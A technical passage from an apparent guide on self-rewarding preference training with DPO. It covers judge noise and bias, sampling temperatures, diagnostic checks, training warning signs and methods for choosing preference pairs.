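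Training the judge raised the final win rate from 35.5% to 39.4% with the same sampling settings. The team also tried replacing the self-judge with Starling-RM-34B, an outside reward model more than four times the size of the model in training. A reward model computes its score directly, so it adds no sampling noise. Removing that noise was not enough to improve the result. After one round, the win rate was 24.6% with the reward model and 27.9% with the self-judge. The team suspects the reward model favored long answers.

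The one clear failure in the table, Llama 3.2 3B, used the same temperature as the larger models that improved. Its length-corrected win rate rose to 3.9% after one round, fell to 2.6% by the third and ended at 3.4%. A small model's judgments may be noisier than a large one's at the same temperature, but the small model may also just be worse at judging.

All these win rates come from GPT-4 models, so they could partly reflect preferences that the judges share with GPT-4. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with the claim that sharing the settings always destroys the signal.

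### What extra candidates add

The systems that improved trained on pairs chosen by score rather than on two random answers. Yuan and colleagues paired the highest- and lowest-scoring of four answers, and Meta-Rewarding chose from near the top and bottom of seven.

To see how much this widens the gap, take $n$ draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A point $x$ lies between the lowest and highest draws unless all the draws are below it, which has probability $\Phi(x)^n$, or all are above it, which has probability $(1-\Phi(x))^n$. Integrating the remaining probability over every $x$ gives the average range:

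$$d_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \Big[1 - \Phi(x)^n - \big(1-\Phi(x)\big)^n\Big]\,dx$$

If answer quality is normally distributed, the average gap between the best and worst answers is 1.13 standard deviations for two draws, 2.06 for four and 2.70 for seven. If the judge made no errors, the answers it picked as the best and worst of seven would therefore be 2.4 times as far apart as two random answers, on average.

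But by picking extreme scores, the pipeline also picks extreme errors. An answer may get the top score because it is good, because the judge happened to overrate it, or both. If $N$ is the noise that remains after averaging, the scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{Q^2+N^2}$, and the average gap between the highest and lowest scores is $d_n\sqrt{Q^2+N^2}$. On average, a share $Q^2/(Q^2+N^2)$ of that gap is real quality and the rest is error, however many candidates there are.

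The next table applies this to the earlier example, where quality has a standard deviation of 0.2 and a single judgment has noise of 0.6. It assumes independent errors and an unbiased judge.

| Candidates | Judgments per answer | Gap in scores | Real lead in quality | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.07 | 60% |
| 2 | 11 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 77% |
| 4 | 3 | 0.82 | 0.21 | 79% |
| 7 | 1 | 1.71 | 0.17 | 73% |
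| 7 | 11 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 96% |

A wide gap in scores is not evidence of a wide gap in quality. Judging seven candidates once each gives the widest score gap, 1.71 points, but only a tenth of it reflects a difference in quality. Averaging eleven judgments shrinks the score gap to 0.73 points but more than doubles the difference in quality.

Extreme answers may be a poor choice even with a good judge. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) reports that the conventional way of building DPO pairs can fail. It recommends using an answer about two standard deviations below the prompt's average reward as the rejected one. If rewards are normally distributed, the lowest of seven answers is on average 1.35 standard deviations below the mean, and it takes about 27 answers to reach two. Most self-rewarding systems generate too few candidates for this to be a problem.

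*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* provides a partial check on these calculations. It had GPT-4 compare pairs of answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and kept the 170 pairs on which GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders. The final self-judging model agreed with GPT-4 on 57.4% of these pairs, even with eleven judgments per answer. When that model instead picked the best and worst of seven answers, GPT-4 agreed with its choice 64.5% of the time, or 79.3% without ties. The formula predicts that a judge with 57.4% accuracy on random pairs would reach about 67% on the extremes of seven. This is only a rough match, because the two tests treat ties differently and 170 pairs leave a standard error of nearly four points.

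The agreement is also far below the 96% in the table. Either the answers differed in quality by much less than the example assumes, or most of the remaining error was consistent, so averaging couldn't remove it. GPT-4's own errors would lower the figure too. The team chose eleven judgments because, in early tests, more gave a similar or worse correlation with human ratings. Random error was probably no longer the main problem in this system, even at a shared temperature of 0.8.

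### Drift toward the top score

In Meta-Rewarding, the judge became more lenient as training went on. Its average score for a fixed set of answers rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 after two rounds. It also began giving scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although the instructions asked for whole numbers. These fractional scores helped it distinguish between good answers, but the paper still lists the crowding of scores near 5 as a limitation because it makes further improvement hard to detect.

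The likely cause is the meta-judge. When two judgments gave different scores, it chose the one that gave the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. Training on these choices teaches the judge to give higher scores.

The meta-judge's position bias also increased. It chose whichever judgment came first 44% of the time in the first round and 68% in the second (88% when the two scores were equal). This bias could affect the candidates' labels only through the judge's training, because the judge scored each answer separately.

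The team stopped training the judge after two rounds and continued training on pairs of answers. The length-corrected win rate still rose from 32.7% to 35.5%, then to 39.4%. These problems came from feeding biased choices back into training, which could also happen if the generator and the judge used different temperatures.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied the generator's and judge's temperatures independently and then measured the trained model. Jin and colleagues varied only the generator's temperature, as did *InCo-DPO*, and both used a separate reward model to label the pairs. Yamauchi and colleagues compared ways of sampling the judge's scores but didn't train a model on the results.

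The systems that improved with shared settings might have improved more with separate ones. Comparing them with systems that used separate temperatures can't show whether this is true, because the models, prompts and numbers of judgments also differed. Finding out would require a two-by-two test, with a low and a high temperature for each role and everything else held constant.

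## How to find out which failure is present

A disappointing training run rarely shows whether the candidates were too alike, the verdicts too random or the judge biased. Testing the candidates and the judge separately can show which, and most of the tests need only a few hundred prompts. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) recommends confirming that a judge is consistent before comparing it with people, since the first step needs no human labels. The table extends that approach to the whole pipeline, starting with the checks that take the least effort.

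| Check | Added cost | Warning sign | Likely failure | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count duplicate answers and tied scores | None | Many of either | No quality gap | Whether tied answers are equal or the scale is too coarse |
| Measure similarity of wording and meaning | No judge calls | High similarity | Possibly no quality gap | Whether the remaining difference affects quality |
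| Swap the order of the answers | One call per pair | The winner changes | Position bias or random error | Whether a stable verdict is right |
| Submit identical texts as a pair | One call per text | The judge prefers one | Position bias or random error | Whether the judge can recognize a better answer |
| Include pairs with a known winner | Two calls per pair, plus making the pairs | The judge misses the winner | Random or misdirected labels | Whether the generator's own candidates differ as much |
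| Score the same candidates repeatedly | Up to 18 calls per prompt | Scores vary more within a candidate than between candidates | Random labels | Whether the difference between candidates is quality or bias |
| Compare a sample with outside labels | Human time or another model | Repeatable verdicts disagree with the labels | Misdirected labels | Errors that the outside labels share |

### Duplicates, ties and similarity

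Jin and colleagues found that below a certain temperature, a model's repeated answers are largely identical and can't form preference pairs. The threshold varied between models and was about 0.9 for the small model Gemma-2-2B. A temperature copied from another model's pipeline can therefore be too low, which you can detect by counting duplicate answers before any judging.

Ties are harder to interpret. If the judge's probability-weighted average scores for the tied answers clearly differ, the judge had a preference that the scale didn't show. If the averages are nearly equal, the answers may be equally good or the judge may have missed the difference.

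Self-BLEU, a common measure of wording, counts how many short word sequences an answer shares with other answers to the same prompt. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) uses one minus this number as its measure of diversity, and plots it against reward because diversity alone doesn't show whether the answers are good. To compare meaning, a separate model can convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It is still necessary to read some pairs, because the answers ending in 408 and 418 would look almost identical on both measures, although only one is correct.

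Variety within one prompt can also be superficial. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained on tasks with several turns could produce reasoning that varied between samples but followed the same templates whatever the task. To detect this, the team calculated the probability of each piece of reasoning under every prompt in a batch. Reasoning that depends on its prompt should usually be most probable under that prompt. Purely templated reasoning would match its own prompt only by chance, which is 1.6% of the time with 64 prompts. One measure based on these probabilities had a correlation of 0.39 with final performance, while entropy, the usual measure of variety, had a slightly negative correlation. The same test could find candidates in preference pairs that differ in wording but would fit almost any question equally well.

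### Swapped, identical and known-winner pairs

When a judge may declare ties, swapping the order of two answers can lead to the same answer winning twice, the same position winning twice, or a win in one order and a tie in the other. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, counted these outcomes separately on 60 pairs in which both answers met the same requirements in different words. Llama-3.1-8B picked a winner every time and Qwen2.5-14B almost every time, so their apparent rates of false preference were similar, but Llama chose the same position twice on 58 pairs and Qwen on only 32. Qwen chose the same answer twice on another 27. Swapping can't show whether those 27 preferences reflect a bias or a real difference that the list of requirements missed.

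These judges ran at temperature 0. If a pipeline samples its verdicts, judging each pair several times in each order separates position bias from random error. Position bias produces steady verdicts within an order but different verdicts between orders.

If the judge is given the same text twice, the right verdict is a tie. Zheng and colleagues used this as a calibration check in 2023. If the judge has to choose, it should pick the first position about half the time. If it scores answers separately, any difference between the two scores is judge noise.

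Finding no errors in a small sample doesn't rule out a low error rate. In one test, Usami and colleagues found no preferences in 102 pairs of identical texts, which still allows a true rate of up to 2.9% at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 5% at the same confidence takes 59 pairs with no preferences. Blank answers should be counted separately. Llama-3.1-8B correctly called a tie on all 40 pairs of ordinary duplicates, but picked a winner in all 80 pairs of empty or whitespace-only texts. Pooling the two groups would have given a misleading error rate of 67%.

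A judge that ties everything would pass the identical-text check, so the procedure also needs pairs with a known winner. Usami and colleagues took 102 prompts from RewardBench 2 and matched each correct answer with a worse one of similar length. They tested two sets of judging instructions, one stricter than the other. Qwen2.5-32B showed no preference between identical texts under either set, but its results on known winners differed:

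| Instructions | Right | Tie | Wrong | Invalid | Right when it picked a winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 168 | 1 | 35 | 0 | 83% |
| Strict | 120 | 67 | 16 | 1 | 88% |

The check should count ties and wrong choices separately. The strict instructions seem much worse if a tie counts as a failure, with 59% correct compared with 82%, but they would give a pipeline that discards ties fewer and somewhat more accurate labels.

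A judge can also pass overall but be weak in one area. In a larger test with another Qwen model, the judge chose the known winner in 80% of calls under the strict instructions, but in only 38% of calls on prompts that tested precise instruction following.

Benchmark pairs may be easier to judge than two samples from one model, so it helps to build pairs with quality gaps of different sizes. Usami and colleagues did this by having one answer meet more of a list of requirements than the other. Llama-3.1-8B chose the better answer 61% of the time when the answers differed by one requirement and every time when they differed by five. A developer could also make a pair by changing 408 to 418 in a copy of a correct answer. But a planted error may be easier to notice than one of the model's own, because the model would rarely make that error. Where a program can check the answers, the fairest known-winner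 pairs consist of a right and a wrong answer that the generator wrote itself.

### Estimating candidate spread and judge noise

A small set of repeated scores can show whether the problem is the candidates or the judge. Suppose the generator writes two candidates for each of 100 prompts, and the judge scores each candidate nine times, in separate calls at the pipeline's usual temperature. The calculation has three steps:

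1. For each candidate, compute the variance of its nine scores, then average over all candidates. Say this gives 0.36. The judge noise $N$ is its square root, 0.6.
2. Average each candidate's nine scores. For each prompt, compute the variance of the two averages, which is half the square of their difference, then average over prompts. Say this gives 0.08.
3. Subtract the noise that remains in the averages, which is 0.36/9, or 0.04.

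$$S^2 = 0.08 - \frac{0.36}{9} = 0.04, \qquad S = 0.2$$

The candidate spread $S$ is 0.2, a third of the noise in a single judgment. Without the subtraction, the estimate would be 0.28. With only one score per candidate, the variance within prompts would be about 0.40, and we couldn't tell from the data that nine-tenths of it was noise. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes the same point about benchmarks, where one run isn't enough to estimate the noise.

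The estimate takes 1,800 judge calls and is still rough. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% range for $S$ with 100 prompts is about 0.13 to 0.25.

These are the values of $Q$ and $N$ in the earlier example, where single judgments gave 60% correct labels. But $S$ includes bias as well as quality, because a length bonus separates two candidates just as consistently as a real difference in quality does. If bias is unrelated to quality, $S^2 = Q^2 + B^2$. If half of the 0.04 is bias, labels based on nine judgments would be correct 67% of the time instead of 75%. You can't tell from repeated scores how much of the 0.04 is bias.

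The spread must come from answers to the same prompt. In Yagubyan's study, 55% of the variance in scores was between questions and 45% was noise from repeated judging. This ratio is much better than the one in the example above, but it describes how well scores separate answers to different questions.

*CyclicJudge* (Zhu et al.) uses the same kind of subtraction, but with five different judges instead of repeated calls to one. On MT-Bench, the variance between a model's answers to one prompt was 0.27 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.08 for GPT-5.2. For Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the subtraction gave a negative number, which was replaced with zero. The paper interprets this as variance that was negligible compared with the noise, not exactly zero. A developer who gets a negative result needs more prompts or more varied candidates before concluding anything about the judge.

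Reporting $S$ and $N$ separately is better than combining them in a reliability score, the share of variance that isn't noise. For one judgment in the example, that share is 0.04/0.40, or 10%. If the candidates had a spread of 0.6, the same judge's share would be 50%. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* treats values above 0.7 as acceptable. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, objects that such values depend on which answers the judge scores. In a simulation with a fixed error rate of 4.72%, a standard reliability coefficient rose from 0.01 to 0.68 as the answers became more varied.

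If a judge only compares answers, its repeated verdicts on a pair show how large its preference is relative to its noise, but not the size of either alone. An even split could mean that the answers are equally good or that the judge is very noisy. If the judge gives consistent verdicts on pairs with a known winner, equally good answers are the more likely explanation.

### Finding bias with outside labels

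Zhu points out that repeated sampling with one judging prompt measures only the randomness of decoding. Testing other claims about a judge requires correct labels or reworded instructions, and rewording takes less work. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains how to separate changes that make a judge harsher on every answer, which don't affect rankings, from changes that reorder the answers. If new wording often reverses the preferred candidate, the original verdicts depended partly on how the instructions were worded. Rewording won't reveal a bias that persists under every wording, such as a preference for longer answers.

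The developer can help separate random from systematic error by running the judge nine times on each pair and comparing its verdicts with human labels. If the judge disagrees with people mainly on pairs where its own verdicts split, random error is the likely cause. If it also disagrees on many pairs where all nine verdicts were the same, it is making systematic errors too. The developer can then look at what the wrongly preferred responses have in common, such as length or a repeated factual mistake.

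Such errors can be one-sided. In Zhu's experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against lists of required points. It accepted 10.4% of the missing points but rejected only 0.1% of those present. Five of the 130 checklist points accounted for 25 of the 85 errors. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested models as essay graders and likewise found that they gave precise scores that were wrong in a direction specific to each judge.

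People disagree about close pairs too, so some pairs in the sample need labels from two people to show how much agreement is possible. Labels from an unrelated model cost less than human labels and can reveal biases peculiar to the original judge. But agreement between the two models is weak evidence that either is right, since models often make the same errors.

### A two-by-two test of temperature

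If the earlier checks suggest that temperature matters, the developer can run the missing experiment from the previous section to find out whether the generator and judge need different settings. For each prompt, the developer generates two candidates at a low temperature and two at a high one. The judge then labels both sets at a low and a high temperature, with the same number of calls each time. Because the judge labels the same texts at both temperatures, one set of outside labels per generator temperature is enough to compare all four combinations.

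Suppose raising the generator's temperature doubles the quality spread from 0.2 to 0.4, and raising the judge's doubles its noise from 0.3 to 0.6. Without bias, the arctangent formula predicts these shares of correct labels:

| | Judge at low temperature | Judge at high temperature |
|---|---|---|
| **Generator at low temperature** | 69% | 60% |
| **Generator at high temperature** | 80% | 69% |

A developer who tried only shared settings would get 69% at both temperatures and might conclude that temperature has no effect. The test can produce other patterns:

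| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A higher generator temperature helps at both judge settings | The quality gap was too small |
| A lower judge temperature helps with both sets of candidates | Judge noise was hiding the gap |
| One of the separate settings clearly beats both shared ones | Sharing a temperature was part of the problem |
| A higher judge temperature helps | Averaging varied scores breaks ties that the steadier judge leaves |
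| All four are equally poor | Bias, a blind spot, or candidates that vary in wording but not quality |
| Labels improve but the trained model doesn't | The candidates may have become worse on average |

The low generator temperature has to be high enough to avoid duplicate answers. A low judge temperature may also leave considerable noise. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that, depending on the judge, sampling temperature caused between 38% and 100% of the variation in repeated scores at temperature 0.7. Estimating $S$ and $N$ for each combination of temperatures would show whether the settings had their intended effects.

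With 500 outside labels for each set of candidates, each percentage has a standard error of about two points. Detecting a difference between trained models is harder because it requires training four models from the same weights on equal numbers of pairs. Using several random seeds for each is preferable, since two win rates measured on 805 prompts can easily differ by four points by chance.

### Warning signs during training

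Some problems become visible only during training. The most useful measurements come from held-out pairs, whose prompts the model hasn't trained on. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) finds that standard DPO memorizes preference labels, so training pairs are a poor guide.

**Held-out loss near 0.693.** If the judge labels a particular answer as chosen with probability $q$, *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) shows that the DPO margin with the lowest expected loss is

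$$m^* = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

If the labels are coin flips, the best margin is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693. If the model becomes confident anyway, its held-out loss rises above that. But the loss can also stay close to 0.693 when the labels contain a signal. If every label has a 60% chance of favoring the better answer, a model that learns this perfectly still has a loss of 0.673. At 75% the loss would be 0.562, and at 90% it would be 0.325.

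Every DPO run that starts from its reference model also begins with a loss of 0.693. In a sample log in Thinking Machines' *DPO guide*, the loss is 0.684 when the run is 8% complete. A low learning rate or a subtle difference between the answers keeps the loss near its starting value for longer. *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (2024) shows mathematically that how fast DPO updates the weights depends on how distinguishable the preferred and rejected behaviors are.

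Training loss helps separate these explanations. Since DPO can memorize, it should reduce the loss on a few dozen pairs even if their labels are random. If it doesn't, the learning rate or the code is probably wrong. If training loss falls but held-out loss doesn't, the labels may contain nothing that applies to new prompts, or there may be too few of them. However, a falling loss doesn't prove the code is correct. *Evaluation Blindness* describes a bug in a widely used implementation of GRPO that corrupted the gradients while the loss decreased normally.

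**Held-out accuracy near 50%.** The documentation for Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* defines accuracy as the share of pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher implicit reward, $\beta h(y)$. Accuracy is meaningless at the start of training, when both rewards are zero. Later, accuracy near 50% suggests random labels, but noisy labels also limit how high accuracy can go. If 60% of the held-out labels are correct, a model that always favors the better answer will agree with only 60% of them. Small samples add uncertainty. The Thinking Machines log reports 56.9% accuracy on 255 pairs, about two standard errors above chance.

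Good loss and accuracy can't rule out misdirected labels. If the same judge, biased toward length, labeled the training and held-out pairs, a model that learns to favor length will do well on both. Accuracy can mislead even with human labels. In *Ultra-DPO*, He, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with DPO on human preferences. Its held-out accuracy kept improving while its win rate against the starting model peaked and then fell. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) explains that a model can get better at ranking the pairs while shifting probability to bad answers outside them.

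**A falling probability for chosen answers** is normal on its own. Hugging Face notes that DPO typically works by making rejected answers less likely, rather than by making chosen ones more likely. In *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the average log-probability of chosen answers fell from −247 to −308 over 1,000 passes through 100 pairs. The average for rejected answers fell further, from −259 to −437, so the gap widened from 12 to 129.

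*From r to Q* (2024) shows why some decline is unavoidable. For answers sampled from the reference model, the average change in log-probability is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[h(y)\big] = -D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

The term on the right is the negative of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model has moved from the reference model. The divergence is zero only if the model hasn't changed, so any change must lower the average. If developers fine-tuned the reference model on the chosen answers before DPO, as they often do, those answers resemble its samples and should become less likely. Self-generated pairs are similar because both candidates come from the reference model in the first round. If the pipeline samples at temperature 1 without top-p and keeps every pair, the average over chosen and rejected answers together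 must fall, although the average for the chosen ones alone could still rise.

Likelihood displacement does harm when the lost probability goes to worse answers. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports a related pattern in a small model, where the chosen and rejected answers both became less likely and probability concentrated on outputs the model was already confident about. The log-probabilities of the pairs can't show where the probability went, so the developer has to sample new answers during training and have people or an unrelated judge compare them with the starting model's. The developer also has to track length and refusals separately. Before training, the CHES score can identify the pairs most likely to cause displacement.

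## How to restore the signal

A remedy aimed at the wrong failure can do harm. Averaging more judgments reduces random noise in the labels, but it also makes biased labels more consistent. Discarding doubtful pairs helps little if nearly every pair lacks a quality gap. It makes sense to start with the candidate responses, because a judge can't pick the better one when the two are equally good.

### Separate temperatures

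In NVIDIA's guide *Generate Preference Data for DPO*, one model, Nemotron 3 Nano 30B, writes response A at temperature 0.9 and response B at 0.3, then judges which is more helpful and correct. NVIDIA wants the two responses to be distinct, and advises widening the temperature gap if the judge returns many ties or unexpected results.

These settings make the two candidates differ, but the judge reuses the settings of response A, so it samples its verdict at 0.9. The 0.9 answer also always comes first in the judge's prompt, so a bias toward the first position would consistently favor high-temperature answers. If the judge chose the first answer in 88% of pairs, DPO would train the model toward the 0.9 answer in those pairs, and so toward text it considers less likely. Shuffling the order and giving the judge its own settings would fix both problems.

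Using two temperatures may not widen the quality gap either. If answers at both temperatures are equally good on average, the typical gap in a mixed pair falls somewhere between the gap for two high-temperature answers and the gap for two low-temperature ones. Gemma's reward gap was 9% wider at 0.8 than at 0.5. If the spread in quality changed in the same proportion, mixing those temperatures would give a gap about 4% narrower than using 0.8 for both answers. Mixing helps more if answers at one temperature are clearly better, but then the pairs mostly train the model to imitate answers at that temperature, which a developer could get by changing the temperature setting.

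### Varying the plan more than the wording

*Intent Factored Generation* describes a way to vary what an answer says without making its wording erratic. The model first writes a short plan, such as a few keywords, at a high temperature. Then, at a lower temperature, it writes the answer from the prompt and the plan. For the question about the sky, one plan might be "air, bouncing balls, blue bounces most" and another "prism, colors hidden in sunlight".

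The argument for two temperatures uses entropy, $H$, which measures how varied a random outcome is. For a plan $i$ and a response $r$,

$$H(r) = H(i) + H(r \mid i) - H(i \mid r)$$

$H(r \mid i)$ measures how much the response varies once the plan is fixed, and $H(i \mid r)$ measures how uncertain the plan remains after reading the response. Sampling the plan at a higher temperature raises $H(i)$. Sampling the response at a higher temperature raises $H(r \mid i)$, but it can also raise $H(i \mid r)$ because the response stops following the plan.

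On 182 recent programming problems, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved 55 within ten attempts when it planned this way and 48 when it didn't. Planning lowered its success rate on a single attempt from 18.7% to 16.5%, but it could still help produce preference pairs, which need a success and a failure on the same problem. If the single-attempt figures are averages over the same ten attempts, the model succeeded on 55% of attempts at the problems it solved with planning, compared with 71% without, which leaves more failures to pair with the successes.

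The benefit depends on the kind of plan. On competition math, one-line summaries of each step raised accuracy from 60.0% to 70.5%, while one-word plans lowered it to 35.3%. Using the same temperature for plan and response worked equally well on math but less well on code, chat and news comments. A chat model trained with plans scored significantly worse on five measures related to toxicity, although it improved on five others. That model learned from an existing preference dataset, so nobody has yet shown that planning produces better self-judged pairs.

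### Pairing models of different strength

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) build preference pairs without a judge. They label a larger model's answer as chosen and a smaller model's as rejected, assuming that the larger model is usually better. They tested this on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had not yet had preference training. The standard dataset for that model contains answers from models of up to about 70 billion parameters, scored by GPT-4o at a cost of about $10,000.

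| Preference pairs | Average on 11 benchmarks after training |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| The same Qwen 3B and 1.5B answers, labeled by GPT-4o | 62.9 |
| Standard Tülu 3 dataset | 63.0 |

Labels that favored the larger model's answer agreed with GPT-4o's on 80.5% of pairs. The chosen answers didn't have to be better than the student's own. The student improved even when it learned to prefer answers from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which averages only 45.8 on these benchmarks, to those from the 0.5B model.

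Geng and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which a student and two teachers are each represented by a direction, and a perfect model by the true direction. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines between the true direction and those of the student, the stronger teacher and the weaker one. Let $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ be the parts of their directions that are perpendicular to the truth, which represent their errors. Training on the difference between the teachers can improve the student if

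$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, e_0 \cdot (e_c - e_r)$$

The left side is the teachers' gap multiplied by a measure of the student's room for improvement. The right side is large when the stronger teacher shares more of the student's errors than the weaker one does. In many dimensions, unrelated errors are almost perpendicular, so the right side is usually close to zero.

The errors are related when the student supplies the chosen answers. Setting $\alpha_c = \alpha_0$ and $e_c = e_0$ turns the condition into $e_0 \cdot e_r > \alpha_r(1-\alpha_0^2)/\alpha_0$, which requires the weaker model to share many of the student's errors. A smaller model from the same family plausibly does. When Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of Llama 3.2 3B, its average on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the labels lowered it to 63.2.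 The differences are small but have the expected signs.

Across 21 pairings of Qwen 2.5 models, widening the gap between the paired answers improved results until the average gap reached about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, after which results leveled off. Training the student to prefer the 72B model's answers to those of the 32B or 14B model made it worse than no training. The student became less likely to produce either answer during that training, and Geng and colleagues suspect that it learned to avoid good answers.

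*What Matters in Data for DPO?* concludes that the quality of the chosen answers matters most, which seems to conflict with delta learning. But Geng and colleagues also found that quality mattered when the chosen answers were much worse than the student's own. Once the chosen answers were about as good as the student's, improving them further added little.

If a model improves when trained with a remedy in place, that is weak evidence that the preference labels were right, unless a run with reversed or shuffled labels does worse. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on math solutions sampled from a single 4-billion-parameter model. Accuracy rose from about 71.1% to 73.0% when the chosen solution was right and the rejected one wrong. It also rose, but by less, when the labels were reversed. They infer that the quality of the reasoning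 matters as well as the final answer, but the gain could also be a general effect of DPO.

### When labels track style or source

DPO can learn any feature that consistently differs between chosen and rejected answers. Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B to prefer answers with three bold section headings to answers with two. Training raised the model's average from 5.9 headings per answer to 81.1, making nearly every word a heading. If the stronger model's answers also have more headings, a student trained on the pairs can learn to add headings as well as, or instead of, learning what makes the answers better.

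Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, found that using other models' answers can make safety training less effective. They built preference pairs for six models in several ways, then measured how often jailbreak prompts drew harmful answers. Models were safest when trained on pairs of their own answers, ranked by a separate reward model. Results were much worse when GPT-4o's answers were the chosen ones and the model's own were rejected, and also when answers came from larger open models. With GPT-4o's answers, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, which suggests that the model had learned to recognize GPT-4o's style. The method of building pairs made little difference on general benchmarks.

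A developer can check for this by training a simple classifier to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. If the classifier separates them easily, that is a warning sign, though a large difference in quality could also be the cause. Letting a judge choose among answers from all the sources weakens the link between an answer's source and its label, because each source can then supply both chosen and rejected answers. In the safety experiments, letting the judge choose worked better than always choosing the stronger model, but not as well as using the model's own answers.

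Some models still need outside answers at first. *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared training on a model's own answers with training on an existing dataset, using one outside judge for both. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already had preference training, and its length-corrected win rate rose from 24.6% to 34.0% with its own answers and to 27.7% with the dataset. Zephyr-7B had not, and its win rate rose from 8.1% to 20.8% with the dataset but only to 13.7% with its own answers. After that first round on the dataset, a second round raised Zephyr's win rate to 33.3% with its own answers and to 23.8% with the dataset.

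### Which answers to pair

When each prompt has many candidate answers, the developer has to choose which two to use. *Finding the Sweet Spot* is the most systematic study of how to choose them. The team sampled 200 answers per prompt at temperature 0.8 and scored them with an outside reward model. For each prompt they picked seven answers: the best, the worst, the one nearest the mean, and those nearest one and two standard deviations above and below it. For each of four models, they built 21 datasets, one for each possible pairing of the seven, and trained the model on each dataset.

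Training usually worked best when the chosen answer was two standard deviations above the mean and the rejected answer was two below. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from a follow-up with 400 answers per prompt. The model's length-corrected win rate was 23.8% before training.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 5 | Worst of 5 | 45.2% |
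| Best of 400 | Worst of 400 | 42.0% |
| Best of 400 | 2 standard deviations below mean | 49.1% |
| Best of 400 | 1 standard deviation below mean | 48.3% |
| Best of 400 | 2 standard deviations above mean | 28.4% |
| 2 standard deviations above mean | 2 standard deviations below mean | 50.7% |
| 2 standard deviations above mean | 1 standard deviation above mean | 35.2% |

Pairs of two good answers taught the model little, as expected from their small quality gap. More surprisingly, pairs with the widest gap, the best answer against the worst, produced the lowest training loss but not the best model. The team attributes this to overfitting on outliers and also argues that a very wide reward gap saturates the DPO loss. The saturation argument is doubtful, because standard DPO uses only the order of the rewards and every pair starts with the same loss. A simpler explanation is that the worst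 of 400 answers is often obviously broken, so the model can learn to avoid it without learning what makes an answer good. Consistent with this, replacing the worst answer gained seven points, while replacing the best one gained less than two.

The paper also gives a rule that takes less compute, which is to reject the worst of five answers and choose the best of as many as the developer can generate. If rewards are normally distributed, the worst of five is on average only 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, but the results in the table suggest this is far enough.

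These results depend on a good reward model. In the running example, an answer that scores two standard deviations above average on a single judgment is only about 0.6 standard deviations better in quality. A noisy self-judge would have to average repeated scores for each answer before this kind of selection was of much use. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* suggests generating a large pool and labeling only the most informative pairs, since answers are cheaper than human labels. That saving largely disappears if the judge has to score the whole pool to find those pairs.

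### From easy pairs to hard ones

In *Curriculum-RLAIF*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) train on pairs of several difficulties, starting with the easiest. The first pairs are answers to contrasting prompts, the method RLCD introduced. They then pair ordinary answers with deliberately bad or deliberately good ones. The last quarter of the data consists of pairs of ordinary answers to the same prompt, the only pairs that need a judge.

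A reward model was trained on the pairs, and the chatbot was then trained against it with reinforcement learning. GPT-4o compared each trained model with its starting point. The table gives the win rates for Llama 3 8B.

| Training pairs | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 88% | 90% | 85% |
| Contrasting pairs only | 85% | 88% | 81% |
| All types, easy to hard | 93% | 95% | 92% |
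| All types, stages in random order | 86% | 87% | 85% |
| All types, hard to easy | 80% | 82% | 81% |

The same pairs in random order did no better than ordinary pairs, so the order mattered more than the mixture. Lin and colleagues argue that starting with noisy labels destabilizes training.

This approach suits a weak judge in one way, because three-quarters of the labels don't depend on it. However, those labels assume that the model can write better or worse answers on request. GPT-4o found the assumed ranking reversed in 11% to 15% of the intermediate pairs from a 2-billion-parameter model, but in only 1% to 3% of those from a 32-billion-parameter one. The judge for the hard pairs was Llama 3.3 70B, which was much larger than most of the models being trained. A small model judging its own answers would be least reliable on the hard pairs, which come last in training. It's also unclear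 whether the order of training pairs matters as much for DPO, which has no separate reward model.

### Dropping, thresholding and softening labels

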